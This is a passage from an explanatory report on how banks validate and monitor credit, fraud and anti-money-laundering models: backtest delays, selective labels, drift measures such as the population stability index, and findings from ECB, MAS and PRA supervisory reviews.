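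If a validator tests 20 segments at a 5% significance level, she should expect about one false alarm even if the model is perfect. Making each test strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm near 5% would, with an asset correlation of 0.04, raise the alarm level for the channel from 3.9% to about 6.4%, and the channel would pass. A validator who already suspects the channel can detect the failure more easily than one who tests every segment, which is another reason to ask about the vetting before launch.

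Many banks avoid the choice by sorting borrowers into grades by PD and testing each grade. In the two-input version of the lender's model, this would work as well as testing the channel, because only channel borrowers have PDs below 5%. A model with hundreds of inputs would probably put some genuinely safe direct borrowers in the same grade as channel borrowers. If channel borrowers made up half of a grade with a PD of 2%, the grade's default rate would be 4%, barely above the alarm level of 3.9%. If they made up a third, the default rate would be about 3.3%, and the grade would pass.

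Validators can also backtest the ranking without dividing borrowers into segments. In the two-input model, the AUC falls from 0.64 to 0.54 when vetting stops. According to Tasche, when non-defaulters outnumber defaulters, the standard error of an AUC of A is at most about √[A(1 − A) / D], where D is the number of defaulters. With 600 defaulters, this is about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.10. A bad economy also distorts the ranking less than the default rate, because it raises the risk of safe and risky borrowers together. Validators could not tell from the lower AUC what had gone wrong, but they would have a reason to look for the segment responsible. In a model with more inputs, the fall would probably be smaller and easier to miss.

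### How long the wait is

All these tests require validators to know who defaulted. The lender opened the channel in June 2026, and its model predicts default within a year. If it makes 10,000 loans in the following twelve months, the last of them will be a year old at the end of May 2028. A backtest of all 10,000 loans would therefore reveal the failure almost two years after it began.

The validators could start with the loans made in June 2026, whose outcomes will be complete by the end of June 2027. About 250 of these loans came through the channel. The model predicted 5 defaults among them, and the validators should see about 15, which is probably enough to justify an investigation. By then, however, the lender will have made about 3,250 loans through the channel over 13 months. Those loans will lead to about 130 more defaults than the model predicted, even if the lender closes the channel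 on the day of the backtest.

A shorter outcome window gives an earlier but weaker signal. The Basel rules count a borrower as in default once a payment is more than 90 days late, or sooner if the bank considers full repayment unlikely. A June borrower who never makes the first payment in July will therefore usually enter default in October. If a third of first-year defaults occur within six months, the June channel loans will have about five defaults by the end of December, compared with the fewer than two that the model would imply. This suggests a problem, but a manager who likes the channel could easily call it chance. Validators could also count borrowers who are 30 days late, although many of them will catch up. Monitoring the model's inputs can give an even earlier warning, because the lender has them on the day of the application.

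Retraining makes a complete backtest harder. If a bank retrains its default model every year, it replaces each version at about the time the first complete outcomes arrive. If it retrains monthly, no version stays in use long enough for a one-year backtest. Validators can pool the predictions of successive versions and test whether the bank's retraining procedure produces accurate PDs. This test may be more useful for a bank that retrains automatically, but a good average over many versions can hide a bad one, just as quiet years hid the crisis in the value-at-risk tests.

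The delay therefore depends on the model's purpose. A value-at-risk model can be checked against outcomes every day and a one-year default model after a year, but an estimate of losses over the life of a mortgage may take decades to check. A long wait also makes the test easy to put off, and supervisors have found European banks with no backtest.

### Outcomes the bank never sees

Waiting does not reveal outcomes that are missing because of the model's own decisions, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This is called the selective labels problem. At the lender with a cut-off of 7%, direct applicants who have missed a payment have a PD of 10%, so they never get a loan. If their true risk fell to 5%, perhaps because of a new debt-advice program, the lender would keep refusing them, and no backtest of its loans would show the mistake.

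A backtest on accepted applicants can reveal that a model is too optimistic about a group, such as the channel borrowers, but not that it is so pessimistic about a group that the bank refuses everyone in it. With such a pessimistic model, the bank misses profitable loans and denies people credit. The error may be especially hard to correct in a learned model that the bank retrains on accepted borrowers, because the new training data include no one from the refused group.

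Monedo's random approvals revealed a distortion in AUCs based only on accepted borrowers, and a larger backtest would not correct it. With 100,000 accepted borrowers, the AUC could be very precise and still just as wrong, because adding accepted borrowers provides no information about refused applicants.

Outcomes can also be late or missing for fraud models. A bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent unless it asks the customer. If the bank lets a fraudulent payment through, it usually finds out when the customer complains, which may take weeks. If nobody complains, the payment stays in the records as legitimate, and the backtest counts the model's failure to flag it as a correct prediction. The model therefore appears to catch a larger share of fraud than it does.

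The records are even weaker for money laundering, because no victim notices a missing payment. Suppose a model monitors 100,000 accounts and sends alerts on 1,000. Investigators find suspicious activity in 100, so 10% of the alerts were useful. This figure is reasonably reliable if the investigators do their work well. But if another 300 accounts were used to launder money without triggering an alert, the model found only a quarter of the cases. The bank can't tell this from its records, which include only the 100 cases the model found.

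These records also make it hard to replace a bad model. Suppose a challenger flags 150 of the 300 accounts that the champion missed. Nobody has investigated them, so the records list them as innocent, and the backtest counts all 150 as false alarms. The challenger will seem worse than the champion because it finds cases the champion missed. Training the challenger on the champion's records has a similar effect, since it will mostly learn to find cases that the bank could already find.

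The bank can investigate a random sample of accounts without alerts, much as a lender can approve a random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse. Checking 1,000 of these 99,000 accounts would double the investigators' work and should find about three cases. From those, the bank could estimate only that it had missed between about 60 and 870 cases in total. Checking 10,000 accounts would narrow the range to roughly 200 to 425, but it would take ten times as many investigations as the alerts themselves.

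## Watching for drift after a model goes live

A bank has to wait months to learn whether new borrowers will repay, but it has their application data the day they apply. Every week or month, it can compare recent applications with the ones used to train its model. A large difference, which practitioners call drift, gives validators a reason to re-examine the model before any repayment outcomes are known.

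### What a bank can monitor before outcomes arrive

Staff usually start by comparing the recent mix of values for each input with the mix in the training data, and then do the same for the PDs. They need to check both because changes in different inputs can cancel out. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) simulated a scorecard in which two inputs shifted but the average PD stayed largely unchanged, so an analyst who watched only the average would have missed the shifts.

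Approval rates are harder to interpret. A rise may mean that applicants have become safer, or that the model has begun to underestimate their risk. Overrides can reflect information that isn't in the data. If loan officers at the invented lender hear that employers no longer vet applicants, they may start refusing applicants from that channel whom the model accepts, and the channel's override rate will rise within weeks. A lender that automates every decision doesn't have this signal.

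Missing or implausible values are often the quickest sign of a broken data feed. If a feed switches from annual to monthly income, nearly every applicant falls into the lowest income band, and monitoring can reveal this implementation error on the first day. A fault in a minor input may still go unnoticed among hundreds of feeds.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). They divide an input or score into bands and compare each band's share of recent cases with its share in the reference data:

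PSI = Σ_j (a_j − e_j) · ln(a_j / e_j)

Here a_j is the actual share in band j and e_j is the expected share. No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so the PSI is zero only if every share is unchanged. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its usual thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. The bank does nothing if the PSI is below 0.1, investigates if it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and considers rebuilding the model if it is above 0.25.

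Suppose the lender opens its partner-employer channel to everyone and the channel's share of borrowers rises from 30% to 60%. With one band for the channel and one for direct borrowers:

PSI = (0.6 − 0.3) · ln(0.6 / 0.3) + (0.4 − 0.7) · ln(0.4 / 0.7) = 0.21 + 0.17 = 0.38

The alarm goes off. A rise to about 45% would have been enough to trigger an investigation, and a rise to about 54% would have passed the upper level.

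But the PSI would also be 0.38 if the lender had signed up more partner employers and all of them still vetted their staff. The model would then be right about every group. If the lender instead opened the channel and vetting stopped, but the share stayed at 30%, the PSI would be zero even though the channel's default rate had tripled. Input monitoring can reveal covariate shift but not pure concept shift, which leaves the inputs unchanged.

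Even when the alarm sounds, other figures may make the change look like good news. If the open channel grows to 60% of applicants, the model's average PD falls from 4.8% to 3.6%. In the two-input version of the model, with a cut-off of 7%, the approval rate rises from 86% to 92%. The lender appears to be attracting safer customers, but its applicants' true default risk has risen to 6%.

Validators can also use the PSI to find the collections leak, but this depends on how the software handles empty bands. Suppose 10% of the training records show at least one call from the collections department. New applicants have never had one, so that band is empty. The formula then requires the logarithm of zero, and du Pisanie and colleagues treat the result as infinite. Potgieter and colleagues' version leaves out empty bands, which gives a PSI of 0.01 and no alarm. If the software replaces the zero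 with a tiny share, such as 0.01%, the PSI is 0.70. A bank should therefore report empty bands separately.

### Alarm levels and sample size

The customary alarm levels for the population stability index (PSI) are the same for 50 borrowers as for a million. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that banks use these levels without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real shifts. If nothing has changed and the sample is reasonably large, the PSI multiplied by the number of borrowers, n, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of bands. The average PSI from chance alone is therefore about (B − 1) / n. With ten bands and 50 borrowers, that is 0.18, which is above the first alarm level.

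Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples for each of several sizes and counted how often the PSI reached 0.25. With ten equal bands, the results were:

| Borrowers | No shift | Moderate shift (true PSI of 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 4.3% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A bank with a small portfolio would often rebuild a model for no reason. Potgieter and colleagues also conclude that the rule misses real shifts in large portfolios, but the table is weaker evidence for that. In a large sample, the PSI settles near its true value of 0.1, so it should rarely reach 0.25. A bank following the customary rule would still investigate at 0.1. Whether a shift of 0.1 justifies more than an investigation depends on how much it harms the model, which the PSI does not measure.

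A conventional significance test adjusts for sample size, but in a large portfolio it can flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a portfolio that was 50% male when the bank built its scorecard and is now 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%. The PSI is only about 0.0001, and hardly anyone would rebuild a scorecard over a change that small.

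Potgieter and colleagues propose that the bank first decide how large a shift it can tolerate, say 5 percentage points in any band, and then test whether the true shift exceeds that. If no band's share changes by more than this tolerance, δ, the portfolio's average PD changes by at most δ times the sum of the bands' PDs. For the lender's two bands, with PDs of 2% and 6%, the limit is 0.05 × 8%, or 0.4 percentage points. This limit assumes that each band's risk stays the same, an assumption that fails when vetting stops.

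### Comparing shift detectors

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) compared the PSI with four other detectors on census data. Each detector checked a new batch of records every day for 30 days without drift. At an alarm level of 0.2 and with 50 records per batch, the PSI gave false alarms on all 30 days. With 150 records it gave them on about 12 days, and with 300 on none. These rates are much higher than those in Potgieter and colleagues' simulation, perhaps because the data had 14 inputs and a chance movement in any of them could set off the alarm.

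Singh then gradually raised the ages in the data by between 5 and 20 years. More sophisticated detectors were not necessarily more sensitive to this drift. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of an input, detected drift on up to 90% of the days when it was present. A classifier trained to tell new records from old ones detected it on at most 46%. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the inputs jointly, detected almost nothing at its default settings.

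A bank that tests 400 inputs a month at the 5% level should expect about 20 false alarms each time, and staff may stop reading them. Singh reports that using a stricter threshold for each test, known as the Bonferroni correction, greatly reduced false alarms but made real drift somewhat harder to detect. However, the detailed results list the same false-alarm counts with and without the correction, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

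The experiment measured whether detectors can detect a shift, but a bank wants to know whether the shift makes the model perform worse. Evidence from a very different field suggests that the two can be almost unrelated. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested monitors on models that process radio signals. An input-drift detector raised an alarm in 38% of the periods when the model's error had grown substantially and in 31% of those when it had barely changed. A monitor that tracked the model's estimation error raised an alarm in 82% and 9% of these periods, respectively. The percentages won't carry over to loan applications, but Leest and colleagues also describe a weak correlation between drift measures and loss of performance in business systems.

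### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) introduces probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), a method for estimating a model's current accuracy directly. It needs old cases with known outcomes and new cases without them.

The bank first trains a classifier to distinguish new applicants from old ones and uses its output to give more weight to old applicants who resemble the new ones. It then recalibrates the model's scores on the weighted old data, which gives each new applicant a probability of default c that suits the new mix. Finally, it works out how well the model should be doing if these probabilities are right:

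estimated performance = average over new applicants of [c · m(d, 1) + (1 − c) · m(d, 0)]

Here d is the model's decision, y is the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), and m(d, y) is the decision's score given that outcome. For accuracy, m is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an accepted applicant with a c of 3% contributes 0.97. AUC needs a slightly longer calculation from the same probabilities.

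Białek and colleagues tested the method on 959 combinations of models and US census datasets. They measured errors in multiples of the variation that chance alone would cause in samples of 2,000 records. The average error in estimating AUC was 1.45 when they assumed no change since the reference period, and 0.99 with PAPE. For accuracy, PAPE reduced the error from 1.62 to 0.97. Chance would have produced an error of about 0.8 even if performance had been constant, so PAPE left little room for improvement on these data. Three of the four researchers worked at NannyML, which develops monitoring software, and the tasks did not include loan defaults.

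PAPE assumes that people with the same inputs carry the same risk as before, and that the old data include people like the new ones. The first assumption fails at the lender. If the channel's share stays at 30%, the new applicants look just like the old ones, so the estimated AUC of the two-input model stays at 0.64 while the true figure falls to 0.54. The estimate is too high because PAPE uses the old outcomes, which come from borrowers whom employers had vetted.

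Any algorithm that estimates a model's accuracy on new unlabeled data must rely on assumptions. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, in general, identifying this accuracy is as hard as identifying the best possible predictor for the new data. They also proposed a method that learns a confidence threshold from old cases and estimates accuracy as the share of new cases above it. In their experiments, mostly on images, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. In Białek and colleagues' tests on census data, the method was barely better than assuming no change in accuracy.

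In Leest and colleagues' music-streaming experiment, the accuracy of the performance estimates depended heavily on the choice of assumption. Reweighting had worked for a real change in behavior but not for a broken database join. The researchers also tried optimal transport, which matches each new record to an old one and assumes that only the recorded inputs have changed. Its estimates of F1 were off by an average of 0.05 for the broken join and 0.41 for the change in behavior. When both problems occurred together, both methods did worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues recommend recording which parts of the data pipeline have failed, so that staff can reproduce the fault on old data with known outcomes.

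Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, instead use disagreement between predictive models as a warning, so they can ignore many harmless shifts. This resembles running several challenger models on live applications. It would help a bank whose new applicants fall where plausible models disagree, but not the invented lender, where models trained on the same records all agree that the channel is safe.

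### How models fared in the pandemic

In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) report a Bank of England survey from August 2020 in which around 35% of banks said the COVID-19 pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine learning models. They think the likely cause was large movements in the economy, including rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which also forced banks to recalibrate traditional models.

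The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) adds that the survey covered 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets. So 35% is about nine banks. The survey classed effects only as small or large, and it relied on what banks reported five months into the pandemic, too early for any loan made since the start to have a full one-year outcome. It is good evidence that the problem was common among large institutions, but little evidence of how severe it was.

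Monitoring a model's inputs would have shown only part of this shock. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that a scorecard for collecting overdue debts can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates already reduce customers' ability to pay. Likewise, a borrower whose employer was about to close might have had the same recorded income and credit history as before. Forbearance also made late payments a less reliable sign of who could not pay, because a borrower with an agreed payment holiday might not count as late even if she could not have paid.

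The evidence doesn't suggest that learned models deteriorate more than traditional ones in a shock, even though they fit the past more closely. Kündig and Sigrist (2024), in *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, compared linear models with models built from decision trees on about 539,000 US mortgages made between 1999 and 2022. The tree-based models, which also allowed for regional effects missing from the inputs, predicted individual defaults slightly better and gave more realistic loss estimates at the beginning and end of the 2008 financial crisis. *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) found that learned models of Chinese companies' borrowing costs predicted better than a traditional rating model between 2020 and 2022. But those models were trained on a moving six-month window, and borrowing costs are visible in the market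 at once. A lender that has to wait a year for defaults couldn't have trained its models on such recent outcomes.

The closest comparison comes from a credit shock in China. *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studied loans that a Chinese financial technology company made between May and September 2017. In November, the central bank unexpectedly tightened the rules on shadow banking, credit became scarce, and the company's default rate rose by 3 percentage points by the end of December. The researchers compared the company's machine learning score with logistic regressions, the usual method for scorecards. The regressions used either the same 20 variables as the score or only the traditional ones.

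All the models ranked borrowers less well after the shock, but the learned score's ranking worsened less. The learned score had an advantage because the company had trained it on more data and had chosen the 20 variables to suit it, but the researchers fitted the regressions to the same loans they were testing, which favored the regressions. When the researchers refitted the regressions on customers from 2015 and 2016, the learned score's lead still widened after the shock. They suggest that the score captured nonlinear relations that matter more under stress, though the company's experience in choosing variables may also have contributed.

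This study shows how well the models ranked existing borrowers when conditions worsened, but not how well they would have scored people who applied afterwards, because all the loans predated the shock. A model that deteriorates less than another may still be too inaccurate to use.

### After the alarm

Before changing a model, staff have to find out what has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks the whole population for marketing, everyone gains an enquiry and many people look riskier. The problem would be in how the bank counts enquiries, so retraining the model would be the wrong response, as it would be for a broken data feed.

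If the PDs are wrong, the quickest statistical remedy is recalibration, which adjusts the PDs without changing how the model ranks people. Suppose the lender finds that 6% of its borrowers defaulted when the model predicted 4.8%, and multiplies every PD by 1.25. This corrects the overall average. But channel borrowers get an average PD of 2.5% when their risk is 6%, and direct borrowers, whose PDs were correct before, get 7.5%. Recalibration works well when everyone's risk has risen by about the same proportion, as it might in a recession, and badly when only one group's risk has changed.

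An overlay is a manual adjustment to a model's output, which a bank can apply without waiting for outcomes. If the partnerships team tells the validators in June 2026 that vetting has ended, the lender can add 4 percentage points to every channel applicant's PD that day, which brings the group's average to the correct 6%. The size of an overlay is a judgment, so validators should challenge it as they would a model. The overlay also needs an end date, because a retrained model's PDs will gradually reflect the new risk, and the lender would then count it twice.

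The lender could also replace the model, either for all applicants or only for those from the channel. The challenger that ignores the channel is a good candidate. Once vetting stops, its AUC of 0.57 is better than the champion's 0.54, and multiplying its PDs by 1.25 makes them almost exactly right. A bank can switch quickly only if it has kept a validated alternative ready to use.

### Retraining and periodic review

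Retraining seems the natural response to drift, but it is slow when outcomes take a year. Suppose the lender retrains every January on the latest three years of loans with complete one-year outcomes, lends the same amount every month, and keeps the channel at 30%. The channel opened in June 2026, so the retrained models would give its borrowers these average PDs:

| Retrained in January | Loans used | Average PD for the channel |
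|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2023–2025 | 2.0% |
| 2028 | 2024–2026 | 2.8% |
| 2029 | 2025–2027 | 4.1% |
| 2030 | 2026–2028 | 5.4% |
| 2031 | 2027–2029 | 6.0% |

The first retrained model repeats the mistake in full, because every loan it was trained on predates the change. A one-year window would give 4.3% in 2028 and 6% in 2029, but it would contain a third as many loans, so the model's other estimates would be less reliable. The lender could do better by adding a variable that marks which loans came after vetting ended, or by leaving out the channel's earlier loans. Either fix requires someone to know that vetting ended, and when.

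Amed and colleagues criticize lenders for retraining models only after performance has clearly declined, and recommend updating them continuously. In their data, models built from many decision trees predicted best but needed frequent updates to stay ahead of other models. Monthly retraining produces twelve versions a year, each of which may behave differently from the last, while a full validation may happen once a year or less often. Validators can't review the inputs, rerun the stress tests and repeat the challenger comparisons by hand every month.

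A practical alternative is to validate the retraining procedure. Validators approve the data sources, the permitted inputs and a set of automatic tests, and set limits beyond which a person must review the new version. The Bank of England drew a similar conclusion from the pandemic and called for more continuous monitoring and validation in place of static methods.

Limits can easily miss gradual drift if they compare each version or month only with the one before. If the lender retrained monthly on a moving three-year window, the channel's PD would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points with each version, and every version would pass a limit of 0.5 points. If the channel's share of borrowers grew by 2 points a month from 30% to 60%, the PSI against the previous month would never exceed about 0.002, although the total shift gives a PSI of 0.38. Validators should therefore compare each version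 with the last one that people reviewed in full, and each month's applicants with the data behind that version.

Automatic tests also lag by as much as the training data. In January 2027, the newest loans with complete one-year outcomes date from December 2025, when employers still vetted everyone in the channel. A monthly comparison of competing models would use those loans, so it would again favor a model that treats the channel as a sign of low risk.

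## What supervisors and researchers found in validated models

Validators rarely learn how many problems they have missed. Someone outside the bank can find out by examining the same model again. European bank supervisors have done this on a large scale, mainly for the models that determine how much capital a bank must hold.

An inspection of this kind tests the validators as well as the model. Suppose a bank's validators have recorded 60 deficiencies in a model, inspectors later record 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The validators found half of what the inspectors found. If the two groups searched independently, the validators probably found about half of all the deficiencies, so the model has around 120, including 20 that neither group found. In practice, inspectors ask for the validation documents before they start, which increases the overlap and makes the validators' share look larger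 than it is.

Supervisors normally publish only their own findings, and some of these will be problems that the validators had reported but the bank had not fixed. A count of findings therefore measures the problems that remained after validation, which may outnumber those the validators missed.

### The European review of 2016 to 2021

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Together with national supervisors, it re-examined the models these banks use for credit risk, market risk and counterparty risk (the risk that a trading partner defaults). The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports on 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. An investigation took a team of seven to nine people about 30 weeks on average, including 14 weeks on site.

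Banks use these models to calculate risk-weighted assets, which determine their capital requirement. The bank multiplies each loan or other exposure by a weight that reflects its risk and adds up the results. If €100 million of loans have a risk weight of 50%, they count as €50 million, and under an 8% requirement the bank must fund them with at least €4 million of capital. With the supervisor's permission, a bank can calculate the weights from its own estimates of PD and of loss given default (LGD), the share of a loan that it loses if the borrower defaults. If the estimates are too low, the bank holds too little capital.

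The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation. They graded each one from F1 (low) to F4 (very high) by its actual or potential effect on the bank's finances, capital, governance or risk control. About 30% were in the top two grades. Most investigations produced at least one of these severe findings:

| Models | Subject of the findings | Investigations with a severe finding |
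|---|---|---|
| Consumer and small-business loans | PD | 67% |
| Consumer and small-business loans | LGD | 95% |
| Loans to larger companies and banks | PD and LGD | 96% |
| Trading | Value-at-risk method | about 60% |
| Counterparty risk | Validation | 63% |

The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using the models. Of its 253 decisions, 74% contained at least one limitation, which restricts or adjusts a model until the bank has fixed the problem. Many limitations required the bank to multiply its PDs by a factor, and almost 65% of these factors were between 1.1 and 1.2. By comparison, the invented lender would need a factor of 1.25 for its whole portfolio after vetting stops, and a factor of 3 for borrowers from the channel.

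The limitations, together with model changes that the ECB approved during the review, added about €275 billion, or 12%, to the risk-weighted assets that these models covered. At a requirement of 8%, that is €22 billion of extra capital. The median increase was 10% and the mean was 26%, so a few models must have been much further off than the rest.

### What the inspectors found about validation

The ECB also reviewed how 55 of the banks managed their credit models in general. It used questionnaires, documents and short visits, so this review was less thorough than the on-site investigations. The ECB sent all 55 banks letters about practices that differed from its reading of the rules. It also sent 21 of them formal decisions, with 45 findings in total. Validation accounted for 14 of the findings, more than any other subject.

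Banks often lacked some of the necessary validation analyses or had no adequate numerical thresholds for judging the results. These gaps were particularly common in backtesting, tests of ranking and stability, and analysis of overrides. Missing thresholds weaken even a well-designed test. If the AUC of the lender's model falls from 0.64 to 0.54 and the bank has never decided how large a fall is acceptable, the validators have to argue about whether this one is acceptable with people who want to keep the model.

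For most PD models, the banks had not properly analyzed whether borrowers in the same grade carried similar risk. Such an analysis could expose the lender's problem even in a grade that mixes channel and direct borrowers.

Some trading banks did not run, or hardly ran, the required backtests on hypothetical portfolios. Many of those that tested their models against actual daily results had not clearly defined which fees to exclude, or had left them in. Others counted exceptions over a period that was not exactly 250 business days. Such backtests can be falsely reassuring, because fees can hide exceptions and a shorter period leaves less time for them to occur.

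Validation was weakest in the small group of banks with their own counterparty models. All eight investigations produced findings about validation, which accounted for 60 of the group's 236 findings. Developers ran most of the backtests and benchmark comparisons. That is acceptable if validators then challenge the work, but the ECB judged the challenge insufficient at four of the eight banks. Backtest results were unsatisfactory at five banks.

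Some banks' organizational structures did not ensure that their validators were independent. The evidence about validators' resources is less direct. The ECB reported that some internal audit functions, which review the validators' work, lacked staff or expertise. It also found understaffing in various units at the banks with counterparty models.

### Errors that a backtest shares with the model

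Several errors that the inspectors found would be hard to detect with the tests described so far, because the same mistake affects both the prediction and the measured outcome. For example, some banks included customers with no loan and no credit limit when they calculated default rates, although such customers rarely default. Suppose 600 of 10,000 borrowers default, a rate of 6%. If the bank also counts 2,000 customers who owe nothing and cannot borrow, the rate falls to 5%. The developers set the PDs to match 5%, the validators calculate the actual rate in the same way, and the model passes the backtest.

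Another error involves the long-run average default rate, which European banks' PDs must match. In the ECB's example, a bank grows from 500 to 2,400 borrowers over seven years while its default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The average of the seven annual rates is 3.1%. Several banks instead divided total defaults by total borrowers, which gives 2.7% in this example, about 11.5% too low. That method gives more weight to years with more borrowers, and banks tend to grow when the economy is good. The simple average treats each year as one observation of the economy, which is more accurate when defaults move together.

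The choice of years can matter even more. In another ECB illustration, the average default rate is 1.6% for 2005 to 2017 but 0.8% for 2013 to 2017, a period that excludes the financial crisis. Only 29% of the consumer and small-business models used at least ten years of data.

Outsiders are more likely to catch errors like these, because a validator who has worked at only one bank may never have seen the default rate calculated differently. The ECB's teams applied the same methods at 65 banks, and specialists compared their reports, which sometimes led to additional findings. A bank could get part of this benefit by hiring validators from other banks, or by having its validators recalculate the default rate from the original loan records without using the developers' code.

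### How much the numbers say about validators

Not all of the 5,800 findings were failures of validation. According to the ECB, some arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently or because the rules had been unclear. Others came from assessing banks against European standards that were still in draft. A bank could have followed its national supervisor's interpretation for years and still received a finding. Its validators would not have missed anything, since they had checked the model against the interpretation then in force.

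For credit risk, the ECB chose the most important and critical models rather than a random sample. These probably receive more attention from validators than other models do, but they are also more complicated. The findings therefore provide little evidence about a bank's minor models.

Most of the models were conventional. The ECB describes scoring functions, rating grades and averages of past default rates, and did not publish expectations for machine learning until 2025. Machine learning might avoid some of the problems, because many findings on consumer and small-business models concerned weak separation of risky borrowers from safe ones, and machine learning is good at separating them. But a badly calculated default rate in the training data would also make a learned model wrong, and missing thresholds would matter just as much.

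Learned models may also be harder for inspectors to criticize. The ECB was more likely to order a bank to change a calculation if the rules prescribed it, and often asked for better documentation, analysis or justification where the rules left the design to the bank. Developers of learned models make many choices that no rule prescribes, so an inspector who suspects a choice is wrong may be able to demand only a better explanation.

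The review was slow to find problems, and banks had a long time to fix them. European banks have been able to use their own credit models for capital since 2007, so some deficiencies may have lasted for most of a decade before inspectors recorded them. Banks then had 12 to 18 months to meet more than 40% of the ECB's demands, and longer for about a third of them. In the meantime, the ECB imposed limitations to make up for capital that was clearly too low, but these do not correct the decisions banks make with the models.

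### Which deficiencies cost capital

Counting findings gives a missing document the same weight as a badly wrong estimate of the probability of default. Beyer and Kund asked in *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models* (2026) whether many small deficiencies in credit models do as much harm as a few large ones. They collected data by hand from 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that ended with a limitation. The period overlaps with the ECB's review, so the two sources are not independent.

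Their main sample follows 50 banks for 24 quarters. For bank i in quarter t, they estimated

A(i, t) = β₁·F1 + β₂·F2 + β₃·F3 + β₄·F4 + controls + α_i + γ_t + ε(i, t)

Here A is the add-on, meaning the extra risk-weighted assets that limitations imposed, divided by the bank's total assets. F1 to F4 are the numbers of open findings of each grade in the previous quarter. The controls include the bank's size, profitability and spare capital. The term α_i absorbs fixed differences between banks, γ_t absorbs events that affected all banks in a quarter, and ε is the remaining error.

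Only the number of F4 findings had a statistically significant effect. Each additional F4 finding was associated with an add-on to risk-weighted assets of about 0.05% of total assets, or €100 million at a bank with €200 billion in total assets. The other grades had effects close to zero, and lower-grade findings did not seem to make severe ones worse. A validation function that closes thirty minor findings but leaves one F4 open therefore does little to reduce the capital shortfall.

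However, this result partly reflects how inspectors assign grades. They grade a deficiency's severity partly by its effect on capital requirements, then impose add-ons where they believe capital is too low. Severity and add-ons would therefore be related even if inspectors were poor judges of models. The full set of variables also explains only 39% of the variation in the size of add-ons.

Beyer and Kund identify data handling as a main source of severe findings. They sorted findings by the part of the EU's capital regulation that the bank had broken, and 8.4% of the data findings were F4, compared with 5.7% of the others. Banks with at least one open data finding also had add-ons that were larger by about 0.6% of total assets. This fits the ECB's review, which examined data in every credit investigation and found weaknesses in how banks monitored data quality and assigned responsibility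 for it.

The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence on severity. The difference between 8.4% and 5.7% is modest. The researchers also singled out data handling after seeing which parts of the regulation mattered in their regressions, so their support for the idea comes from the same inspections that led them to it. In one of their robustness checks, the link with add-ons was no longer statistically significant. Still, poor data handling is a plausible cause of large errors, because any fault in the bank's records will also affect validators' tests that use those records.

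### Reviews of learned models

Supervisors have published much less about learned models, and nothing comparable to the ECB's counts. In mid-2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed how selected banks manage AI and described the results in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). The banks used learned models, often built from decision trees, to detect fraud and money laundering, estimate early loan repayments and predict what customers might buy.

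One bank required independent validation for all its AI. Most of the others required it only for AI they rated as higher-risk, and used peer review for the rest. Peer reviewers are also developers, usually from another team in the same unit or reporting line. They may well understand the model better than a validator would, but they share a manager with the model's developers and may later need a favorable review from them.

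Reserving validators for the riskiest models is a reasonable use of scarce experts if the bank rates its models correctly, but British supervisors found that banks do not always do so. In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) held two meetings about machine learning with the chief risk officers of 21 firms. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe cases in which a firm's ratings contradicted its own policy. For example, a policy might rate every machine learning model as at least medium complexity while the firm's model list rated some as low. At a bank with the rule common in Singapore, such a mistake could mean that no independent person ever examines the model.

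The PRA also criticized how often firms monitored their models. Firms often said the frequency depended on a model's risk rating, but their policies generally set no numerical limits. If a model recalibrates itself, many versions may go into use between six-monthly checks. The PRA suggested tracking small changes as they accumulate, setting measurable triggers for a new validation, and approving a fallback model in advance. Singapore's banks allowed automatic retraining of such models on newer data but not automatic changes to their design, a restriction that helps but does not prevent underspecification.

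The PRA was more pessimistic about explanation tools than much of the research. It warned that SHAP, LIME and similar tools are likely to mislead when inputs are correlated, and showed rankings in which inputs that were truly 35th or 36th in importance came second. Blattner and Spiess had found more agreement among the better tools once related inputs were grouped. The PRA's example, like Alonso and Carbó's tests, also compares the tools with the true drivers in the data, not with what the model relies on. Even so, the example is a good reason for validators to test their tools on the model they are validating.

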